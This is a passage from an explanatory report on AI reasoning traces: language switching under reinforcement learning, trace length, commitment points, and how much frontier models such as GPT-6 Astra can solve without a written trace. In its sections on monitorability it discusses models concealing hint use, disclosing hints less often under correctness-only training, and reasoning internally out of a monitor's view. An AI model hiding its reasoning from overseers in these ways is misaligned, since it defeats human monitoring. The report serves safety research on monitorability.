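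When one 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on English problems, the share of its responses that switched languages rose from 25% to 100% by step 1,800. At the start, responses with a switch had a higher average reward than the rest (0.44 against 0.28), and GRPO reinforces whatever appears in above-average outputs. For example, if 8 of 16 outputs contain Chinese words and 5 of those are correct, against 3 of the other 8, each correct output gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The outputs with Chinese then average +0.25 and the others −0.25, so training makes Chinese words more common whether or not they helped the model reach the correct answer.

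At step 1,200, however, responses without a switch did better (0.61 against 0.56). All the percentages in this experiment are multiples of 1/64, so the samples may have been as small as 64 responses. If so, only nine responses at step 1,200 had no switch.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested questions in 15 languages and found that models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. They scored mixing by identifying the language of each line and computing the entropy, which is 0 if every line is in the same language. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored higher than any open model,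 with 0.84 on college mathematics. Some of the rise with difficulty may be an artifact, since it is hard to identify the language of a line that is mostly symbols.

The distilled models also mixed languages more than the models they started from. On logic puzzles, the 70-billion-parameter model's language-mixing score rose from 0.07 to 0.23. DeepSeek-AI had filtered mixed-language traces out of the distillation data, so these models can't simply have copied the mixing. Wang, Lange and colleagues suggest that the data were so heavily English and Chinese that the models used those languages even for questions in other languages.

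Language mixing seems rarer in some later models, since all five that Emmons and colleagues graded scored close to full marks for legibility, which covers the language of the trace.

### When English takes over the whole trace

Outcome-based training can make small models stop reasoning in the language of the question. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes three small models trained with GRPO on grade-school math problems in five languages. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on Ukrainian problems, the share of Ukrainian words in its traces fell from 83% to 0.3%. Most of the drop came between steps 100 and 250, and accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose from 54% to 71% over the whole run. The two more multilingual models still produced Chinese and Japanese traces after training. Harder problems increased language switching. After 2,000 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B's traces were still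 94% Korean when it trained only on easy problems, but 14.5% Korean when the training set also included hard ones.

Language switching affects what a multilingual benchmark measures. If a model does better on Ukrainian items because it now reasons in English, the higher score isn't evidence of better reasoning in Ukrainian.

*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 70 competition problems at successive stages of its training. The table gives averages over five languages other than English.

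| Stage | Traces in the question's language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 39.8% | 76.2% |
| After fine-tuning on translated traces | 99.4% | 61.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning, correctness only | 8.7% | 60.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning, correctness and language (instead of correctness only) | 99.8% | 60.1% |

Rewarding correctness alone undid the fine-tuning. The run in the last row used two language rewards, one after the other:

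additive reward = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × L

gated reward = C × (0.7 + 0.3 × L)

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and L rises from 0 to 1 with the share of the trace in the right language. For an Arabic question, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in Arabic gets a reward of 0.3 under the additive formula and 0 under the gated one. A correct answer reasoned in English gets 0.7 under both. R1's language reward was additive.

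The language reward barely lowered accuracy here, although that run also trained for longer. Both runs ended about 16 points less accurate than the released model, and nearly all of that drop came with the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on English traces alone lowered accuracy on English problems by about as much, so the choice of language probably wasn't the cause.

### What happens when a model must keep to one language?

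Li, Xin and colleagues restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to one language while it reasoned. On 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, Chinese-only reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems. But on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, Chinese-only reasoning was more accurate than free switching.

They then looked at individual switches in the exam data, some natural and some forced, comparing complete responses with and without a switch at a given point. At 76% of the 2,670 points, switching made no difference to whether the answer was correct. At 14% it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and at 10% it did the opposite. Any small change to a long trace can alter the answer, so chance probably accounts for some of the 14% and the 10%. A small classifier that predicted which switches would help, and allowed or forced only those, raised accuracy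 by 1.6 percentage points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 on the exam. These modest gains varied a good deal between random splits of the data.

Blocking tokens may also be harmful in itself, as the researchers point out, because it makes the model write text it normally wouldn't. The 5.6-point drop may therefore overstate how much switching helps.

The effect also depends on which language the model must use. Wang, Lange and colleagues restricted models to one writing system on logic puzzles. For Hindi questions, allowing only Latin letters improved accuracy by 44% to 115%, while allowing only Hindi's own script gave the worst results. For English, French and Chinese questions, the native script did about as well as no restriction, and the foreign script did worse.

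Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, used a gentler method. They began the trace with a sentence in the user's language saying that the model would think in that language. With a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this raised the share of traces in the user's language from 46% to 98% on AIME problems, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 70% to 72%.

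These models had little practice at reasoning in most of the languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) gave nine small models that practice, rewarding correct answers and adding a bonus for reasoning either in English or in the language of the question. Reasoning in English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. Dobler and colleagues left out languages that a model used in fewer than 2.5% of its traces before training, because the bonus can't reinforce behavior that rarely occurs. This probably excluded some of the languages with the largest gaps.

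Reasoning in English isn't always better. According to earlier work cited in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), forcing a model to reason in the language of the question hurts performance on reasoning-heavy tasks but improves it on questions rooted in a particular culture.

### Saving tokens, training data or noise?

Switching sometimes saves tokens. Li, Xin and colleagues point out that "undefined" is one token for QwQ-32B-Preview, while each of the two Chinese equivalents takes two and is more ambiguous. But neither language is reliably shorter. The same model averaged 1,517 tokens on the exam questions in Chinese and 2,474 in English, but 11,095 in Chinese and 6,742 in English on AIME. In coding tasks, *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Chinese prompts took 1.28 times as many tokens as English ones with one model and 0.98 times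 as many with another. Rewarding only correct answers also gives no incentive for brevity, unless the trace hits the length limit. Saving tokens might explain an occasional switched word, but not why whole traces turn to English.

The training data explain that better. OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text, drifted to English in all five languages, while the two more multilingual models stayed in Chinese and Japanese. Wang, Lange and colleagues also examined the internal layers of a model distilled from R1, using a method that converts each layer's activations into the word they most resemble. Even for Hindi questions, these words were mostly in Latin script until the final layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the traces.

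Noise also contributes to language switching. In *Logic-RL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on English logic puzzles gradually began using Chinese words in its traces. Responses containing them generally scored lower, so the words probably weren't helping, although hard puzzles might produce both more Chinese and more mistakes. In the Ukrainian experiment, sampling at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.8 instead of 1.0 largely prevented the drift. 81% of the words stayed Ukrainian, and accuracy was about 5 points lower.

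These results are consistent with each other if random sampling introduces another language and the reward reinforces it where the model reasons better in it. Stray words that make no difference may persist as leftover habits. A cleaner test would assign the language of the trace at random, as *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) plans to do. It will group traces by assigned language, even when the model used another, so that switching languages more often on difficult questions can't bias the comparison.

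### Human readers and automated readers

Translation mostly makes a mixed-language trace readable, but the incoherent strings of tokens in some copies of R1's traces have no meaning to translate. A Ukrainian speaker who doesn't read English also needs a translation of an all-English trace, and asking the model to reason in another language may not work. When Li, Li and colleagues gave the released Qwen3-4B an English problem and asked it to reason in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, it never did.

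A language model can usually read traces that mix Chinese and English, but it may do worse with languages that are rarer in its training data. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models usually got more questions right from Swahili and Telugu traces once these were translated into English. Simpler tools can fail even on common languages. In a hint test, a keyword search for "professor" would miss 教授, so it would count a trace that admits in Chinese to using the hint as concealing it.

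Translation can also hide mistakes, because a translator who tidies up the wording could remove an error that a reviewer needs to see. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, analyzed traces from 15 models in 18 languages and found that switching can read smoothly while using the wrong terms, as it often did with Burmese prompts. Accurate switching was associated with correct answers, and fluent switching with wrong ones.

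### What a trace reviewer should record

- **The languages of the question, the trace and the answer, separately.** An answer in the user's language says little about the language of the reasoning.
- **How often the trace switches.** Lin and Jurgens use the number of switches divided by the number of tokens minus one, so a 101-token trace with four switches scores 0.04. Across their larger set of traces, dense switching went with wrong answers, though their first analysis found no significant link.
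- **What each switch contains.** A technical term or a stock phrase such as "Final Answer" matters less than a step of the working. Li, Xin and colleagues noticed that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, and that it often still failed.
- **The original passage next to its translation, and who or what translated it.** The reviewer should mark separately any passage that makes no sense even in translation.
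- **Whether the developer rewarded or forced a single language, if known.** A tidy English trace may only show that the developer trained the model to write one.

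## Do longer and more exploratory traces reveal more?

Longer traces reveal more until the model settles on an answer, and usually little after that. The open models that researchers have tested often settle well before the trace ends. Outcome-based training tends to lengthen traces on hard mathematics, but some of the added text is repetition or checking that changes nothing.

### How traces grow during training

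R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes one sudden jump in both length and accuracy to a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

Smaller models trained on mathematics often show the same growth. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the responses of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations, while its performance more than tripled. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), response length and reward both began to rise faster around training step 680.

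Response length changes differently with other tasks and starting models. In *GeometryZero* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter models wrote longer responses at first, then shorter ones, then longer ones again, while responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO shortened and did not lengthen again. Length barely changed in *Rank-R1* (2025), which trained models to rank documents by relevance. The researchers suggest that the task was easy and that their instruction-tuned models already reasoned adequately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank responses to almost nothing. Outcome rewards seem to lengthen traces mainly where writing more helps a model get more answers right.

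Length can also grow for reasons that have nothing to do with the problem. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model and a smaller one of 104 billion parameters, and traced part of the growth to how the algorithm adds up its updates. Leaving out a correction factor, the two options for an output with advantage A and n tokens are

token-level: A × Σ log π(token)

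sample-level: (A / n) × Σ log π(token)

where π is the probability that the model gives each token. Under the token-level rule, a correct output of 5,000 tokens contributes ten times as many terms as a correct output of 500. Long wrong outputs also count for more, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee growth. In the experiments on the smaller model, though, the token-level rule lengthened responses considerably and the sample-level rule kept their length flat.

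Tang and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly, which they call "length inertia". Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but added very little reward. In another run, the format reward didn't require the model to stop after its answer, and the model learned to add endless garbled text.

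Some reported growth in response length is not additional reasoning. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-7B often repeated itself until it hit the length limit. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), training without a length penalty left the reasoning about as long as before, while the final answers grew rapidly. The reasoning would have appeared to grow if only total response length had been measured.

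### Backtracking, self-checking and trying alternatives

Backtracking means going back to change an earlier decision, usually after an error. On the cupcake item, a model might write "60 × 2½ is 150, which is far too much. The recipe serves 4, so I need the number of groups." Self-checking means testing a result without abandoning it, as in "15 × 2 is 30, plus 7.5, fine". Trying an alternative means solving the problem another way, such as working out 0.625 cups per child and multiplying by 60.

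Researchers often detect these behaviors by counting words. *SRPO* (2025) groups "recheck" and "double check" as rechecking, "wait" and "maybe" as hesitation, and "another way" as exploring, and reports that such behavior became more frequent during training. DeepSeek-AI asked three experts for reflective words, and the ten on the final list became five to seven times as common in R1-Zero's responses. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

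Word counts are a crude measure of reflection. The experts' list included "but", which can appear without any reconsidering, as in "but the recipe serves 4". DeepSeek-AI reports a rise in the count, which would increase with response length even if the words' share of the text stayed the same. The spike in "wait" also came at about the time the company doubled the length limit.

### Did training create these behaviors?

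DeepSeek-AI presents reflection as emerging through reinforcement learning, but other evidence suggests that most models could already reflect before it. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers gave models reasoning that led to a wrong answer and found that some recovered, at stages throughout pretraining. Adding "Wait," to the end of a model's own incorrect reasoning could be enough to make it acknowledge the mistake. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also concludes that self-reflection develops during pretraining.

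In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They counted a model as using the word if it appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that use "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
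| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

In the 18 runs in the top row, accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 points. The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model went from 10.8% to 91.4%, though the low starting score partly reflects an awkward prompt format. Yet the model wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens, and no other reflective phrase on the researchers' list took its place.

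In OLMo-3, the rate of the word "Wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4, but a different version of GRPO, starting from the same base model, slightly lowered it. Kou and colleagues also taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to open sentences with "Wait" and then trained it on correct answers. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

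How often a model writes "wait" therefore mostly reflects its training data and the details of its training, not how well it reasons. Kou and colleagues tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, on English mathematics, so their results can't establish what happened in R1-Zero. A model can also reconsider a step without using any of the words a study counts.

In an experiment with OLMo-3, the word "wait" carried some information about whether an error came before it. The model continued partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted. After reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared in the next two sentences for 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without one, up from 47.1% and 19.9% before training. If one step in ten contained an error, only about a quarter of the trained model's "waits" would follow a real one, compared with a fifth before training.

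Language model labels of revisions aren't necessarily more reliable. Based on expert labels of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, the estimated rate of genuine revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning, but one automated judge's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

### What exploration can reveal

A longer trace can give a reader more steps to check, and abandoned attempts show which approaches the model considered. If a model nearly answers 150 but writes only "15 × 2½ = 37.5", the reader can't see the error it almost made.

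Changes of direction also tend to appear where a model is unsure. Using their probe, Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident of its final answer from start to finish in 215 of 522 traces on general-knowledge questions. Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the rest. On a Python question, the model's confidence shifted at about the point where a difference between Python 2 and Python 3 came up in its trace. On a history question, it went through all four options three times with no change in confidence.

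A trace full of reconsiderations is some evidence that the model had real uncertainty, but a single "wait" doesn't reliably mark the moment when its confidence shifted. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts in confidence within ten steps of each change of direction and got inconsistent results across models and benchmarks.

Exploratory traces can also include candid remarks. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the model decides that a problem is missing a condition and writes "I'll wing it and go with 2". In another, it writes "I think I've heard of this problem before". Both remarks would matter to someone checking a benchmark result, since the first suggests that the model guessed and the second that it had memorized the problem. However, Tang and colleagues suspect that the model picked up such phrases from internet forums, so they may be imitation and need checking like any other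 claim in a trace.

### Finding the point of commitment

Researchers have looked for the point where a model settles on its answer by cutting traces short, reading internal activations, and sampling many continuations from the same place. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used cuts. They ended the trace after each sentence in turn, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence pᵢ in that answer. The change at sentence i is

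Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. Suppose a model's confidence on the cupcake item is 0.20 with no trace, then 0.22, 0.25, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95 after each of five sentences. The largest change is 0.65, at the third sentence, so the model commits 60% of the way through.

Scalena and colleagues tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Gemma-4-26B often committed to an answer after 13–23% of its trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The formula for locating this point would find one even if confidence rose gradually, but for gpt-oss-20b the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually did rise sharply at one sentence. The study excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the percentages would probably be lower for a benchmark as a whole.

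Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes held a different answer with some confidence and then dropped it. Traces with such temporary guesses were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306). When the model solved the same mathematics problem several times, pairs of traces typically shared 71% of their temporary guesses. This is some of the best evidence that exploration before commitment is real, since random filler would be unlikely to repeat the same wrong guesses.

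To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. Corrupting 20% of the numbers up to the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they corrupted the text after it. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the first case they also deleted the rest of the trace, which left the model no later working to use. Corrupting half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the text after the boundary still has some effect.

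In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used internal activations to estimate when nine open models committed to an answer. They converted the activations at each step into word probabilities and counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3. This measure agreed with whether the answer had appeared in the text on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had already stopped changing while the written reasoning continued. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy practically unchanged. The method can't detect commitment to a wrong answer because it tracks only the correct one.

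A comparison of Qwen2.5 models with versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces found no consistent effect of reasoning training. Agreement between the internal signal and the text was about the same for both versions at 7 billion parameters, higher in the fine-tuned version at 14 billion (0.56 against 0.50), and lower in the fine-tuned version at 32 billion (0.56 against 0.66).

Not every model commits to a decision early. In *Why2Speak*, probes at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted one model's decision to act or hold back no better than the text of the prompt did. A probe at the end was almost perfect, scoring 0.976 where 0.5 is chance. That probe may partly be detecting a conclusion the trace had just stated, but the earlier ones give no sign that the model had already decided.

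These studies also disagree about what determines the timing. Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered most, Scalena and colleagues found that the model family did, and Li, Yang and colleagues found that the benchmark did. Their measures and models differ, so nobody can yet apply a figure such as "halfway through" from one study to another model's trace.

### What comes after the answer

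*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analyzed only the text of traces from eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked every place where a trace produced a candidate answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

More than 90% of the reflections between consecutive candidate answers left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where the first answer came later. A lot of visible checking may therefore mean that the problem was easy.

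Later text can still be useful. Correcting even a few answers matters on a difficult benchmark, and Scalena and colleagues note that the extra steps might help with follow-up questions or calibrate the model's confidence. When they used a probe to stop traces at the estimated boundary, the quickest setting saved 39% of the tokens on a mathematics benchmark but kept only 89% of the original accuracy. A more cautious setting saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

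Shorter traces can be more faithful. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded two 14-billion-parameter models when other models, given part of a trace, continued it to the same answer. After further fine-tuning on correct answers, the rate at which the models disclosed using hints rose by 2.5 points on average, and their traces were shorter and more direct. Training the same models on correctness alone raised accuracy by 2.9 points but lowered the disclosure rate by 1.8.

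### Thinking longer and training longer

Letting a finished model think longer gives it room for steps it would otherwise have to skip, but doesn't change its habits. The extra steps should help a reader on hard problems and make little difference on problems where the model settles on an answer early. Tang and colleagues' final model has three modes that users can choose between. On the 2026 AIME problems, it scored 68.8% in the low mode with an average of 2,353 tokens, 90.8% in the medium mode with 8,085, and 91.4% in the high mode with 20,817, so most of the gain came between the low and medium modes. They had trained the model for these modes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra thinking time, and they didn't compare the modes for faithfulness.

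Training with longer responses changes how the model writes on every problem, even easy ones. Xiong and colleagues, for example, found that traces became less monitorable as the length limit in training increased. Rewarding length directly doesn't seem to produce better reasoning either. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), such a reward made responses much longer but left accuracy about the same. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several ways of encouraging length, and all but one hurt performance.

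A fine-tuning experiment by Kang and colleagues may explain why long traces still seem to be good training material. They cut existing traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Training on the text that follows a first answer may therefore help a model solve problems, even if writing similar text itself does little to improve its answer.

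### A 6,000-token trace with three methods

Suppose a benchmark item asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. A model gives the correct answer, 400, with a 6,000-token trace that goes as follows.

- **Tokens 1 to 700:** It starts listing the numbers (1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on) and gives up because the list is too long.
- **Tokens 701 to 1,500:** It subtracts the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5, which leaves 300. It then notices that it has subtracted the 100 multiples of 10 twice, adds them back, and gets 400.
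- **Tokens 1,501 to 6,000:** It writes "Wait, let me double-check", applies Euler's formula (1,000 × ½ × ⅘ = 400), and repeats both calculations several times.

A reviewer who can run the model cuts the trace at several points and samples 20 answers from each point. The results below are invented.

| Cut after token | Answers of 400, out of 20 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 |
| 700 | 3 | 500 |
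| 1,400 | 4 | 300 |
| 1,500 | 19 | 400 |
| 6,000 | 20 | 400 |

The reviewer may conclude that the model settled on 400 between tokens 1,400 and 1,500, when it added back the multiples of 10. The model can't have used Euler's formula to reach the answer, because the formula came afterwards. The last 4,500 tokens, three-quarters of the trace, were at most a check.

The cuts don't prove that the model followed the subtraction as written. The reviewer can test that by altering a step, as Jia and Mu did, for example by changing "200 multiples of 5" to "250". An answer of 350 would show that the model relies on its written working, while 400 would be inconclusive. To find out whether the abandoned list helped, the reviewer would have to delete it and repeat the cuts.

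If the model had answered 400 in 19 of 20 attempts without writing a trace, none of the three methods could count as evidence of how it solved the problem, even though two of them are valid.

With a closed model, the reviewer may have only the text of the trace. The trace contains a complete solution by subtraction, finished at token 1,500, and a later one by Euler's formula. The reviewer can't tell from the text whether the model had settled on 400 before writing either solution, so saying that "the model solved the problem and verified it by a second method" would claim more than the text supports.

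## How much can the newest models solve without writing it down?

Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can solve some problems that take a skilled person 15 to 40 minutes, though it succeeds only about half the time. Earlier models could do this only with much shorter problems. The gain seems to come mainly from better pretraining, so outcome-based reinforcement learning is probably not the main reason newer models need their traces less. Most of this evidence comes from frontier models, whereas most experiments comparing models before and after training used small open ones.

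### Why a transformer has to write at all

Korbak and colleagues compare the reasoning trace to working memory. They argue that a transformer has to write out long calculations because information cannot flow from later layers back to earlier ones within a single pass. The number of layers limits how many steps the network can take in a row when each step needs the result of the one before.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a network has 60 layers and needs two of them for each step. It can take 30 steps before it has to write a token. A problem with 100 sequential steps needs four passes through the network, so the model must write at least three tokens before its answer. With a vocabulary of 130,000, a token holds only about 17 bits, so a model that has to keep track of several intermediate results will usually need more than three.

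The limit applies to steps that depend on each other, not to the total amount of work. Adding 64 numbers one after another takes 63 steps, but a network can add them in pairs, then add the 32 results in pairs, and so on, which takes six rounds. A solution that fills half a page may therefore fit in a single pass.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to write out its reasoning and its propensity to do so when it doesn't have to. This habit can still be informative, but training or a change in the prompt can remove it. Even when a model has to write, only some of its reasoning must appear in the text, and the part a reader most wants to know about may stay inside the network.

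### What weakens the argument

The necessity argument depends on how much a network can do per token, and developers keep increasing that. A model may learn to do a step in one layer instead of two, or to recall a result that it used to calculate. On the cupcake item, a model that has memorized that 15 × 2½ is 37.5 needs one fewer step. If the invented network above needed only one layer per step, it could take 60 steps in a row and would have to write only one token before its answer to the 100-step problem.

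Developers can also run the same layers several times before the model writes a token. This technique is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped transformer. Four loops through the invented network would allow 120 steps, so the 100-step problem would need no written steps. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that models with such designs might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI says that the model uses only a little recurrent depth and that this had little effect on how monitorable it is.

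### The AI Security Institute's measurement

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reported on how well monitors can still follow them. As part of the study, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could only solve problems that take about 6 minutes.

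Both figures describe how hard the problems are, not how long the model took. The abstract of the study itself, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), gives no figures in minutes, but it concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

AISI's September estimate was lower, at 30 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this evaluation along with AISI's caution that the model may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the result. AISI also had little time for testing. This kind of test can't distinguish remembering an answer from reasoning without writing, since neither produces written steps.

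### How the minutes are estimated

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an online post from a group that ran its own tests, shows how such an estimate works. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.)

1. Someone estimates how long a skilled person would need for each problem.
2. The researchers tell the model to give its final answer as the very first token of its reply, and check that it used no hidden reasoning tokens.
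3. They correct the scores for lucky guesses and fit a curve that falls as the human time rises.
4. The time at which the curve passes 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of time, which works out to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and s is the steepness. In the group's main estimate for GPT-6 Astra, h is 18.7 minutes and s is about 0.55. The curve then gives a success rate of 84% on one-minute problems and 34% on one-hour problems. A horizon of 19 minutes therefore doesn't mean that the model solves everything shorter and nothing longer. For an 80% success rate, the horizon is only about a minute and a half.

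The group had trouble estimating how much the newest models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Its suite has 37 benchmarks, 31 of them with one-token answers, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% or more on ten. The model failed so few long problems that there is very little data to constrain the curve. The group tried several workarounds, which gave very different results.

| Benchmarks in the estimate | 50% horizon |
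|---|---|
| All 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus three imaginary ones (4, 8 and 16 hours) that the model fails completely | 43 minutes |
| The same 31, plus ten imaginary ones (2 to 96 hours) that it fails completely | 18.7 minutes |
| Only the benchmarks where scores still vary | 9.2 minutes |

The second figure is the median of repeated resampling, and the others are single fits. A commenter asked what justified the imaginary benchmarks. The reply was that GPT-6 Astra already scores badly on some benchmarks whose tasks take humans little time, such as KenKen and Sudoku, so it would probably fail some very long tasks. That seems reasonable, but it makes part of the estimate an assumption. The group concluded that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

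Estimating the horizon on competition mathematics alone required no imaginary benchmarks, because the model's scores there still varied with difficulty. The estimate was 15 minutes in a single fit and 24 minutes after resampling, with an interval of 17 to 41. AISI's figures of 30 and 40 minutes both fall within that interval, the second near the top. The two groups' estimates are therefore similar, though either group could have used problems the model had seen.

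### Which problems still need written steps?

The single number hides large differences between tasks. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's accuracy in the same tests, with no trace at all.

| Task | Correct without a trace |
|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 100% |
| School arithmetic problems | 97% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 92% |
| GPQA | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
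| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Hash calculations | 20% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 15% |

The model answered each question once, so these scores don't measure how often it would get a particular question right. Guessing alone would also earn about a quarter of the points on a multiple-choice test like GPQA.

How long a problem takes people is a poor guide to whether the model can solve it without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was well under a minute on KenKen, against at least 15 minutes on competition mathematics. Grid puzzles like KenKen and Sudoku require trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it fails, and these dependent steps should be hard to fit into one pass. Contest problems often take people a long time because they have to find the right idea, which the model may simply recognize. This explanation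 is a guess, since the tests didn't look inside the model.

The group also tested filler by adding a list of counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) after each question, which gave the model more tokens to compute over but no useful information. On competition mathematics, adding 500 numbers raised accuracy from 77% to about 89%. The gain on GPQA was about 4 points, and on one test of strategic reasoning, adding ten numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points.

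A trace can therefore help by giving the network room to compute, whatever the words mean. A model that does worse without its trace did not necessarily use the reasoning written there. Comparing the trace with filler of the same length is a better test. *Why2Speak* used this kind of comparison, and removing the reasoning had less effect than replacing it with neutral text.

### Pretraining, architecture or outcome rewards?

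OpenAI's November 2026 study of what affects monitorability separately examined how well a model reasons without a trace and its controllability, or how well it can follow instructions about what its trace should contain. OpenAI found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

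The measure of pretraining was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to this power. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its perplexity is about 2.8, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options each time. A model that gave them 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 would score about 1.6.

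A better predictor would plausibly need to write less, because ordinary text often states a result without the working. To predict "37.5" right after "For 60 children, the amount of cocoa in cups is", a network has to do the calculation before it writes anything, and pretraining rewards it for getting that number right. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of Korbak and colleagues' paper, argues more broadly that most of a model's intelligence comes from this kind of prediction.

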